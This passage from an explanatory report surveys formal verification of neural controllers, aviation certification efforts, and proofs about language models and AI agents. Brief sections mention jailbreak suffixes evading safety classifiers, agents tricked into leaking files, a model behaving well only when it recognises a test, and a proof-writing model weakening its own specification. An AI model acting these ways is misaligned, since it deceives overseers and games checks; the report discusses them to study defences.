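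Closed-loop verification has no equivalent. Sasaki and colleagues say that ARCH-COMP still describes its specifications in a plain text file, and suggest a standard format that would define the initial set and the property. They also consider putting the connection between controller and plant, the control period and the specification in a single file. This would remove some of the ambiguity in the current descriptions. For example, the quadrotor must reach a range of heights and "remain within these bounds" with a horizon of 5 seconds, but the text doesn't give a deadline for first reaching that range.

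### When the specification is wrong

The clearest count of such failures comes from ordinary software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs by testing the systems and reading the code. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The other 11 were in unverified code that connects the proved parts to the operating system and the network, where the proofs relied on false assumptions.

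They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. So the proofs held, and the remaining faults were in the assumptions and specifications. Three systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, and none of them contained a neural network. But a learned controller depends on at least as many assumptions, as the racing car's lidar showed.

The ARCH-COMP reports contain smaller slips of the same kind:

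- In 2020, the pendulum had to stay in range from step 10 to step 20, which is 0.5 to 1 second. The version for continuous time asked for 10 to 20 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had corrected this by 2022.
- VerticalCAS tells pilots to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per second. Both are faster than sound, and the intended unit must be feet per minute. The mistake appears in all three reports.
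- The time until the two aircraft's paths cross should fall by one every second, and the 2020 equation says so. In 2022 and 2026 the equation has a plus sign, so the time grows.

These may be only misprints. CORA's plots for VerticalCAS count down, which suggests that its developers used the right sign. But a tool that followed the text literally would model a pilot who never reaches the required climb rate and so never stops accelerating. According to Johnson and colleagues, NNV found VerticalCAS unsafe at all four starting speeds in 2020, with either choice of acceleration. Two years later, the same tool proved three of those eight cases safe with the same written specification. Unless the networks had changed, one of the two analyses must have been wrong.

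Defenders of formal methods often reply that writing a specification is useful even when the proof fails, because it forces people to decide what they want. Property 2 for ACAS Xu supports this. Its failure drew the team's attention to the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The team concluded that the requirement had been too strict and published its reasons. Property 8 is weaker support, since simulations had already shown the same fault.

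The value of a failed proof depends on what people do next. They can repair the controller, as the ACAS Xu team planned to do for property 8, or change the requirement, and either can be right. But a reader who sees only the changed requirement can't tell whether the engineers learned something or just adjusted the limit until the controller passed. Katz and colleagues give the original requirement for property 2, the failure and the explanation, so an outsider has enough information to disagree with them. The 2026 report gives only the new starting angles for the pendulum.

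## Have regulators or companies relied on such proofs?

Regulators accept mathematical proofs as evidence about ordinary aircraft software. Airbus replaced some tests of its A380 flight software with proofs, and in 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-333, which explains how a company can claim certification credit for formal methods. There is no published case of a regulator certifying a product, or a company deploying one, based on a formal proof about a neural network. An unpublished case may exist, because companies rarely release their certification files. The public material consists of research studies, draft rules, and safety cases that depend on other evidence.

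### An estimator for worn bearings

The study with the closest links to a regulator is ForMuLA, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace finished in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a neural network that estimates how much useful life remains in an aircraft's mechanical bearings. The estimates are for maintenance crews on the ground, so the network is not a controller.

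Collins also gave three versions of the estimator to VNN-COMP, the open-loop competition. Kaulen and colleagues list them as having 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor measurements taken over a window of time. The competition asks about three kinds of properties:

- Robustness: if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays close to its original value.
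- Monotonicity: if readings shift steadily by 5% to 20%, the estimate moves in the right direction. More wear should not mean a longer predicted life, for example.
- If-then rules: if the inputs are within certain ranges, so is the estimate.

The first two are local, meaning each proof covers only the surroundings of one recorded point. Engineers want a global property, such as stability for every input the estimator could receive. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with local ones around the points of the test dataset, so that existing tools could handle the verification. They combined over-approximation with a search for counterexamples. In a footnote, they leave to future work the evidence for this replacement and limits on the error it introduces.

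EASA concluded that some formal methods are an efficient "means of compliance" with objectives in its concept paper, the agency's guidance on machine learning. The study focused on objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and trained model, and also covered robustness and intended behaviour. EASA thereby endorsed a type of evidence but did not certify the estimator.

The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, also sets a standard that is hard to meet with local proofs. Under objective LM-16, EASA expects a developer to confirm "coverage of the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" when ensuring stability. The ODD, or operational design domain, is the full range of conditions for which the component is designed. The competition's robustness properties cover only changes around recorded points, and to no more than 16 of at least 400 inputs (4%). A developer would need some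 other argument for the rest of the domain.

### Why testing alone worries aviation engineers

Darren Cofer, who worked on the bearing estimator at Collins, explained the appeal of proofs in a May 2023 talk. For conventional aircraft software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code the tests never reach may do something nobody asked for. A neural network reaches 100% on this measure too easily, since a single test runs nearly all of its arithmetic (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Engineers also can't trace a weight back to a requirement, as they can with a line of code.

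Cofer suggests starting with two kinds of networks. If a failure would have only minor effects, developers could test the network as a black box. For more critical uses, they could start with networks that have a few numerical inputs with known limits, like those for ACAS Xu. They would then have to justify a claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer thinks complex networks can't yet meet these requirements. Collins's bearing estimator has at least 400 inputs, so it doesn't fit easily into the second group.

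Researchers have done similar work on Boeing's networks. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed two Boeing systems, looking for conditions under which they operate safely and for counterexamples. Cofer describes a separate analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

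In a collision avoidance demonstration, Collins used a monitor and a backup planner so that the system did not rely on the network being right. The backup planner produced a second plan, and the monitor predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and chose between them, so the two together acted as a shield. The team also tried the monitor with a deliberately defective network.

### Rules still in draft

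EASA has not finished its rules for AI. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

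In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, which makes the paper much more relevant to learned controllers, since many are trained that way.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a separate industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will describe how companies should build and certify aircraft products that contain AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

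It is unclear how much weight aviation regulators will give to formal proof. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote at the 2026 DATE conference, predicts in its abstract that formal methods will play a large role. But a four-page overview that EASA (2026) wrote for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and checks on data as evidence, and does not mention formal proof. The omission may mean little in such a short paper. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual applications towards general standards, so its first decisions may reveal more than its written policy.

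### A proof about collision advice without a network

Researchers have also applied formal methods to a collision avoidance system that uses no neural network. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues studied a version of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, that tells pilots to climb or descend. The FAA was still developing ACAS X at the time. Engineers had written the model of an encounter and the penalty for each outcome by hand, and a computer had used these to generate a table of advice.

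The team began with the physics instead of the table and worked out when a piece of advice is safe. Suppose an intruder is flying level at the same altitude, and the advice is to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder is at least 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, the minimum rises to 10.6 seconds.

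Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind with a theorem prover. The conditions contain symbols for speeds and delays, so one proof covers every value that fits the assumptions. The team then compared the actual table with the conditions and found states where the table's advice conflicted with the conditions.

This approach separates two tasks that most closed-loop proofs about networks combine. The theorem covers how aircraft move, so checking the system only requires looking up its advice in the table. If a network replaced the table, the check would require bounds on the network's output over whole regions, as in the ACAS Xu proofs. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the intruder keeps a steady course and the pilot follows the advice. It helped find faults in a draft of the system, but that doesn't mean the FAA relied on it to approve the finished version.

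### What driverless cars rely on

Waymo and Aurora operate driverless vehicles on public roads in the United States, and both use safety cases. Waymo has published its method and Aurora has published a framework of claims, but neither has published a complete case with all its evidence. The published material relies on hazard analysis, simulation, track tests, road mileage and procedures for approving new software, and not on any proof about a neural network.

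Waymo has published the best safety data. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. These results come from the real system in real traffic, so they don't depend on assuming that a model of the sensors is accurate.

Deaths are too rare for that many miles to show whether the death rate is lower than human drivers'. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. There is even less evidence about the newest software, because older versions drove most of the miles.

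Aurora had driven even fewer miles, about 3 million under supervision, when it began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. If no one had died in those miles, the rule would show only that the death rate was below one per million miles, a limit about 90 times the US average.

Simulation can focus on dangerous cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving the car that had to respond to another driver's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of an always-attentive human driver. These results depend on how realistic the reconstructions are, just as a proof depends on its plant model.

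The main standards leave the choice of evidence largely to the developer. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many hazards and mistakes that the case should address, but doesn't set a minimum mileage. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including requirements, data, testing and monitoring. Neither requires a proof about the network. ISO 26262, an older standard for conventional car electronics, recommends formal verification of software at its two highest risk levels but doesn't require it.

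The clearest use of proof in this industry concerns rules for driving. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum gap resembles the earlier formula for two braking cars, but allows the following car to accelerate at a during the reaction time t:

v·t + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with t = 1, a = 3, b = 6 and c = 8, the required gap is 66 metres, compared with 49 if the follower doesn't accelerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the RSS rules, there would be no collisions in their model. Mobileye builds these rules into its driving software, which is probably the nearest any company has come to relying on a proof of this kind. But the theorem takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given, and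 doesn't cover the neural networks that estimate many of them in practice.

### Where a proof fits in the argument

As in the cruise control example, a proof supports one subclaim, and other evidence has to support the proof's assumptions. AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, organises this evidence for learned components. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Formal proof belongs in the verification stage, alongside testing. It can show that the trained network meets a requirement as written. Developers have to establish in the requirements stage that the requirement is the right one, and in the deployment stage that the network still meets it inside the real system.

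*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021), is a published argument that gives proof a limited job of this kind. They wanted to save memory by replacing most of the ACAS Xu lookup table with neural networks, while keeping part of the table as a safety net. In simplified form, the argument needs four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
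| Wherever the network is in charge, its advice is acceptable by the table's standard | Formal proof, one region at a time |
| Everywhere else, the system uses the table | Ordinary software verification |
| The table gives good advice | Simulation and analysis of ACAS X |
| The sensors and computer behave as the proof assumes | Tests on the real equipment |

This design is attractive because a failed proof doesn't stop the project. If the verifier can't verify the network in some region, the system keeps the table for that region and uses more memory. The proof doesn't help with the third subclaim, because it uses the table as the standard for judging the network.

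A safety case can also follow AMLAS without any formal proof about its network. In 2022 Markus Borg and colleagues published such a case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they tested in simulation. One requirement is that SMIRK's network detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and the evidence for this is a count of detections on test images. A proof couldn't replace that count, because no formula defines which images show a pedestrian, just as none defines which show a runway.

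### Should regulators ask for more proof?

The case for requiring proof is strongest where testing is least reliable. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that testing can lack good measures of coverage. For example, Bak and Tran's backward search found ACAS Xu collisions at speeds where 150 million random simulations had found none. Requiring proof would also give developers a reason to build components that are easier to verify. Verifying small networks now takes little time, since the best tools settle each ACAS Xu question in under two minutes.

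Some of the enthusiasm comes from companies with a commercial interest. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" as one of Collins's goals for the EASA project. This interest doesn't make Collins's technical case wrong, but regulators should also listen to developers who would have to meet the requirement without such expertise.

However, the workshop report describes serious problems with scaling formal verification, and says it often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a picture shows a pedestrian. A strict requirement could therefore exclude most vision systems, including ones with good safety records. It could also encourage developers to prove something easy and irrelevant, or to choose a less accurate network because it is easier to verify. It might also take money away from sensor testing, although sensors caused most of the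 racing car's crashes.

EASA's rules are still in draft, and how much evidence will be enough is also unsettled. NASA (2024) identifies evidence that it considers relevant and necessary for assuring learned components in aircraft, but its further suggestions are preliminary. EASA says the assurance effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system.

Requiring proofs for all learned controllers would be premature, but the objections are much weaker for a network with five numerical inputs and an exact specification. A regulator could reasonably expect the developer of such a network to provide a proof or explain why they don't have one. For a vision system, it would make more sense to ask for proofs about the monitor and backup that limit what the network can do, along with tests of the sensors that all three depend on.

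## What has been proved about language models and AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by issuing commands, such as running a program or sending an email. It fits the definition of a learned controller because it maps observations (the text it has read so far) to actions. But its plant consists of computers, websites and people, and nobody has equations for how those will respond. No closed-loop proof comparable to the quadrotor's seems to exist for a general-purpose agent.

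Researchers have instead proved robustness and accuracy for small language networks, and bounded how often large models fail on a given type of prompt. They have also proved properties of ordinary software that surrounds a model or that a model has written. The software proofs grew greatly in 2026, but the networks with proved properties are still small.

### Replacing words with synonyms

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Suppose a classifier reads a film review and decides whether it is positive. If the review has 20 words and each has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to write it. A verifier can enclose each word and its synonyms in a region of numbers, then calculate bounds on the network's output for all these regions at once, as it would for a range of sensor readings in a controller. If the bounds show that the "positive"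 score is always the highest, no choice of these synonyms changes the classification.

Almost all current language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. In a step called attention, a transformer updates each word's numbers with a weighted average of the other words' numbers, and the weights also depend on the words. If two words both have the value 1 and their weights are w and 1 − w, their weighted average is exactly 1. A tool that only bounds each weight separately, between 0.2 and 0.8, gets a range of 0.4 to 1.6 for that average because it doesn't use the fact that the weights add up to 1.

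Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. It handled classifiers with up to three layers and changes to one or two words. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes to verify classifiers with up to 12 layers. For some long sentences, they certified that the classification would stay the same even if every word could change to a synonym at once. Mao Ye and colleagues certified classifiers based on BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, by averaging the classifier's answers over random synonyms. As with CROP, the certificate applies to the averaged classifier and holds with high probability.

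These properties are much narrower than a safety claim. *Science of Safe AI* criticises robustness research in general for using narrow and artificial threats. A film-review classifier has only two possible answers, so "the same answer" has an exact meaning. A chatbot may reasonably word its reply differently when the question changes slightly, and no formula separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

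### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A robustness proof covers only inputs close to a chosen one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted guarantees that cover every input. They tried to shorten the proofs by first reverse engineering how the network does its task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

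Researchers trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. If the two largest inputs are 50 and 40, for example, 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as 40, so the network outputs 50.

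There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the team could also run each network on all of them and compare.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
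| Also simplify two parts of the network | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Simplify those parts further | 28.3% | 2 million |

The 95.3% proof relies on a theorem that if one of these transformers is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. Using the theorem cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The last three proofs need about the same amount of computation for a network this small, but the more simplified ones would scale better to larger networks.

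The bounds drop mainly because the shorter proofs lose track of how quantities depend on one another. Suppose y is between 0 and 10, z is between 0 and 1, and we want a lower bound on

y + (10 − y + z)

Minimising the two parts separately gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0. Moving the second part's average over z, 10.5 − y, into the first part makes the first part a constant, 10.5. The second part becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. The bound is now 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, the exact minimum. Without a trick of this kind, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9% for the same amount of work.

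Such tricks did not work on some errors. One part of the network is a product of several matrices, each close to a much simpler matrix. When Gross and colleagues substituted the simpler matrices one by one and assumed the worst about how the small errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will probably be worse in networks with many layers.

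In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned the multiplication tables of finite groups. They proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in roughly a third of the time it takes to check every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests also using compact proofs to grade explanations of how a network works, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. That looks more achievable than guaranteeing the safety of a large model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 21 million times as many as each of Gross and colleagues' networks. A bound on average accuracy also requires a right answer for every input, and doesn't limit how bad the wrong answers can be.

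### Counting failures

Another approach treats the model as a black box. An engineer specifies a distribution of prompts, draws a random sample, and uses the number of failures to bound the failure rate. This works for a model of any size, even one the engineer can only reach over the internet.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 independently drawn prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be

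(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.03%, this is just under 5%. So either the rate is below about 0.03%, or the engineer has seen a result that had a less than 1 in 20 chance of happening. This is what "95% confidence" means here and where the 3/n rule comes from. If the model had failed five times, the usual 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 0.016% to 0.117%.

QuaCer, which Isha Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses intervals of this kind. One version draws questions from a large network of linked facts and bounds how often a model answers correctly. Another adds random text to the start of a prompt and bounds how often the answers are biased. Lumos, a later system from the same group, lets an engineer write the prompt distribution as a short program. One use is testing models that read both pictures and text on driving scenes.

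A proof over all inputs would rule out failures too rare to show up in a sample. For example, a model might misbehave only when the prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. If every test prompt includes a random eight-digit number, 10,000 tests have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the problem, but an attacker who knows the number can trigger the failure every time. The 0.03% is a rate for prompts drawn from the specified distribution, which is not how attackers choose theirs.

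Even without an attacker, a failure rate of 0.03% may be too high. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could fail up to 300 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. For factual questions, a program can compare the answer with a stored one. For bias, a person or another model usually judges the answer, so the bound covers only the failures that the judge recognises.

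### Checking an agent's commands

The software around an agent is much easier to reason about than the model. Developers can place a program between the agent and its tools to check every command before it runs. This program is a shield, like the filter that kept x between −2 and 2, and a proof about the shield doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose a company wants to ensure that an agent never sends a message outside the company after reading a confidential file. The checking program needs to remember only one thing, a flag that starts at 0:

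- If the agent opens a confidential file, set the flag to 1.
- If the agent tries to send a message outside the company and the flag is 1, block it.
- Allow everything else, and never reset the flag.

The invariant is that the flag is 1 whenever the agent has read a confidential file. The invariant holds at the start and no single command can break it, so the rule holds for any number of commands, even if somebody has tricked the agent into trying to leak the file.

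The proof assumes that every command goes through the checker and that confidential files carry the right label. If an employee pastes a confidential paragraph into an unlabelled file, the agent can read it there and send it anywhere. The rule also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that opens one confidential file while answering a customer can no longer send the reply.

A similar argument can protect a filter that screens prompts. Attackers sometimes add a string of nonsense to a harmful request so that a classifier no longer recognises it. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the filter checks the prompt 21 times, with the last 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens removed, and rejects it if any version looks harmful. One of those versions is the original request, so if the classifier recognises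 the original as harmful, the filter rejects the prompt whatever tokens were added. But the proof doesn't cover harmful requests that the classifier would miss even without the added tokens, and checking 21 versions makes false alarms more likely.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked what would do most to improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties, such as preventing an agent from sending data out without permission, came ninth for importance, and frameworks for agents' permissions came third. The list describes both as work still to do. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

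### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, presented what was then the largest set of AI-written software proofs. Anthropic and a startup called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing tests. All the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. A test shows that the library handled one input without failing. The corresponding theorem extends this to every input of less than 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has over 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test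 Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. A typical binary with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude's reasoning. While trying to write the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

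The guarantees have limits:

- They cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common than the x86 and ARM chips in most computers and phones.
- The model of the machine leaves out multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading libraries when the program starts) and faulty hardware.
- For most of the libraries, the theorem is only that the program doesn't crash. A library could satisfy it and return the wrong answer every time.

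Claude did prove a stronger result about zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, showing that it follows its published standard.

Other teams soon reduced the hardware limitation. On 30 October the security firm Zellic published a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. According to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, the project had started only in mid-September. The version of glibc's text-comparison routine that Zellic had to analyse takes 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the simpler library that Anthropic used. The theorem assumes one specific processor and no interference from outside the program, and it still excludes dynamic linking and multithreading.

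In November Google DeepMind covered ARM. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that past messages stay secret if somebody later steals a key. The work took four weeks, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof concerns a small test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out the rest of Signal's library.

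The team also tried the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws. It found the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is a good test of a specification, because one that is too weak would have let the flawed versions pass.

### What cheap proofs leave to people

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs kept formal verification out of most software projects. In *lf-lean*, a project by the company Theorem, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct. The models did 97% without help. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people working alone would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. Theorem sells this kind of work, but even if its estimate is ten times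 too high, the models saved months of work.

People still have to read the specification. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that somebody has to trust. The definitions are 0.4% of the total, but they are as long as a substantial program, and a mistake in them could make the whole proof irrelevant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck. Their employer sells help with both, but the evidence supports their claim.

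In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often a verifier's approval falls short of a useful guarantee. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems with an existing method for generating verified code. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no statement about what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a separate specification, though this is a crude measure because a program can contain a good requirement of its own.

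A program can also have a requirement that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with the requirement

result ≥ 0

A program that always returns 0 meets the specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own system, every program has to refer to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen. This matters more if the model that writes the proof also writes the specification, because it can then make its own task easier. In DeepMind's system, people guide the specification and approve it before the proof agents start.

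Proved code also runs on top of unproved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean, another proof checker. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one in the software that runs Lean programs. Most of the bugs in the 2017 study of distributed systems were also in unproved code around the proofs.

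If proofs were easy to produce, the company whose coding agent proposes updates to customers' machines could prove the lowest-level mathematical claims in its safety argument. It could verify its release program and permission rules, and require a no-crash proof with each change, an idea that *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes as "proof-carrying code completions". But these proofs would not show whether the company's reviewers miss harmful changes, or what the agent will try to do.

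The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, acknowledged that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". No 2026 result appears to change that for the behaviour of frontier models. Claude's proof that a library never crashes holds no matter who calls the library, but it does not show what Claude will do when a user asks it to delete a database.

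## Which gaps could better tools close, and which look structural?

Some gaps between today's proofs and a safety case for advanced AI exist only because verification takes so much computation. They would close if a tool could instantly determine whether any precise statement about a network, a program or a set of equations is true. Any gaps that remained would be structural, meaning that no faster tool could close them.

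### The six demands with free verification

The table applies this test to the six things that a safety claim must fix.

| Demand | What the proofs fix | What a claim about advanced AI needs | Would a gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A network, in closed loops usually with at most 1,000 neurons, and equations for its plant | A model with its tools, memory and safeguards | Partly. Size would not matter, but someone must still show that the running system matches the proof |
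| Harm | A limit on numbers, such as a gap in metres | Events such as a mass outage | Yes, wherever nobody can define the harm exactly |
| Conditions | A range of starting states or inputs | Whatever users, websites and staff might do | Partly. The ranges could be as wide as the engineer liked, but nobody has equations for people |
| Opposition | Disturbances or sensor errors up to a stated size | Attackers, and possibly the model itself | Less than elsewhere. Attacks that the proof leaves out would remain |
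| Duration | Seconds, or no limit if the equations never change | Weeks or months of use | Partly. Long horizons would be easy, but the world would still change |
| Confidence | Certainty about the equations | A probability about the world | Yes |

If verification took almost no time or compute, it would help a great deal with models that work against their overseers. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would fail verification, because a proof about all its inputs also covers the ones it would receive in use. The engineer would still need a formula for misbehaviour. One exists for "outputs the command that releases an update", but not for "writes a subtly harmful change".

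Confidence would improve much less, because free verification does nothing about the chance that the equations are wrong.

### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is the best-known obstacle to scaling verification. The problem is to decide whether any input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. One can easily check a proposed input by running the network, but finding one that works can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle, because a network can encode the puzzle.

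Take three unknowns a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the condition "a is 1, or b is 0, or c is 1". The expression

1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

equals 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which is the only way to break the condition, and equals 1 otherwise. To rule out fractions, the engineer can also require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each unknown x. Between 0 and 1, that happens only at 0 and 1 themselves. A network that adds up 100 such conditions can then output 100 only if some choice of zeros and ones satisfies them all. A tool that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, which few computer scientists believe to be possible.

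The theorem is about the hardest networks, and there is no reason to think that training a controller produces one. It also describes how computation grows when the number of inputs is unlimited. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons, and so 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only five inputs. In five dimensions, 50 flat cuts divide a region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so the networks' six layers of 50 neurons can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ of those combinations. That is still far too many to list, but good bounds eliminate most of them together.

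Because verification is NP-complete, every tool will almost certainly fail on some networks. A developer who needs a proof can try to build a network that a tool can verify.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The navigation benchmark shows how much training can affect verification. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. Sasaki and colleagues report the same pattern for other tools. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the standard controller, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in under 8 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

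The speed-up was 180-fold for CORA but only sixfold for CROWN-Reach, and both figures come from one task and one pair of networks, so the gain elsewhere is uncertain. Robust training also does not guarantee safety. The double pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, and all three tools that analysed the more robust one found that it violates its specification, although that specification sets tighter limits than the other controller's.

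*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a more radical option, extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as verified code. In the paper's example, a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't do the same for how they recognise their mother. The approach looks promising for controllers with a few numerical inputs, but less so for language models, because much of what they do seems closer to recognising a face.

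### Theorems about what nobody can prove

Some critics think more resources would not remove the obstacle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". Several theorems that seem to support this view each rule out less than they appear to.

Michael Akintunde and colleagues studied closed loops in which the controller is a ReLU network and the plant follows piecewise-linear rules. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such loop, whether it ever reaches a given kind of state. To prove this, they constructed a loop that simulates an arbitrary computer program and stores the program's memory in the decimal places of two numbers.

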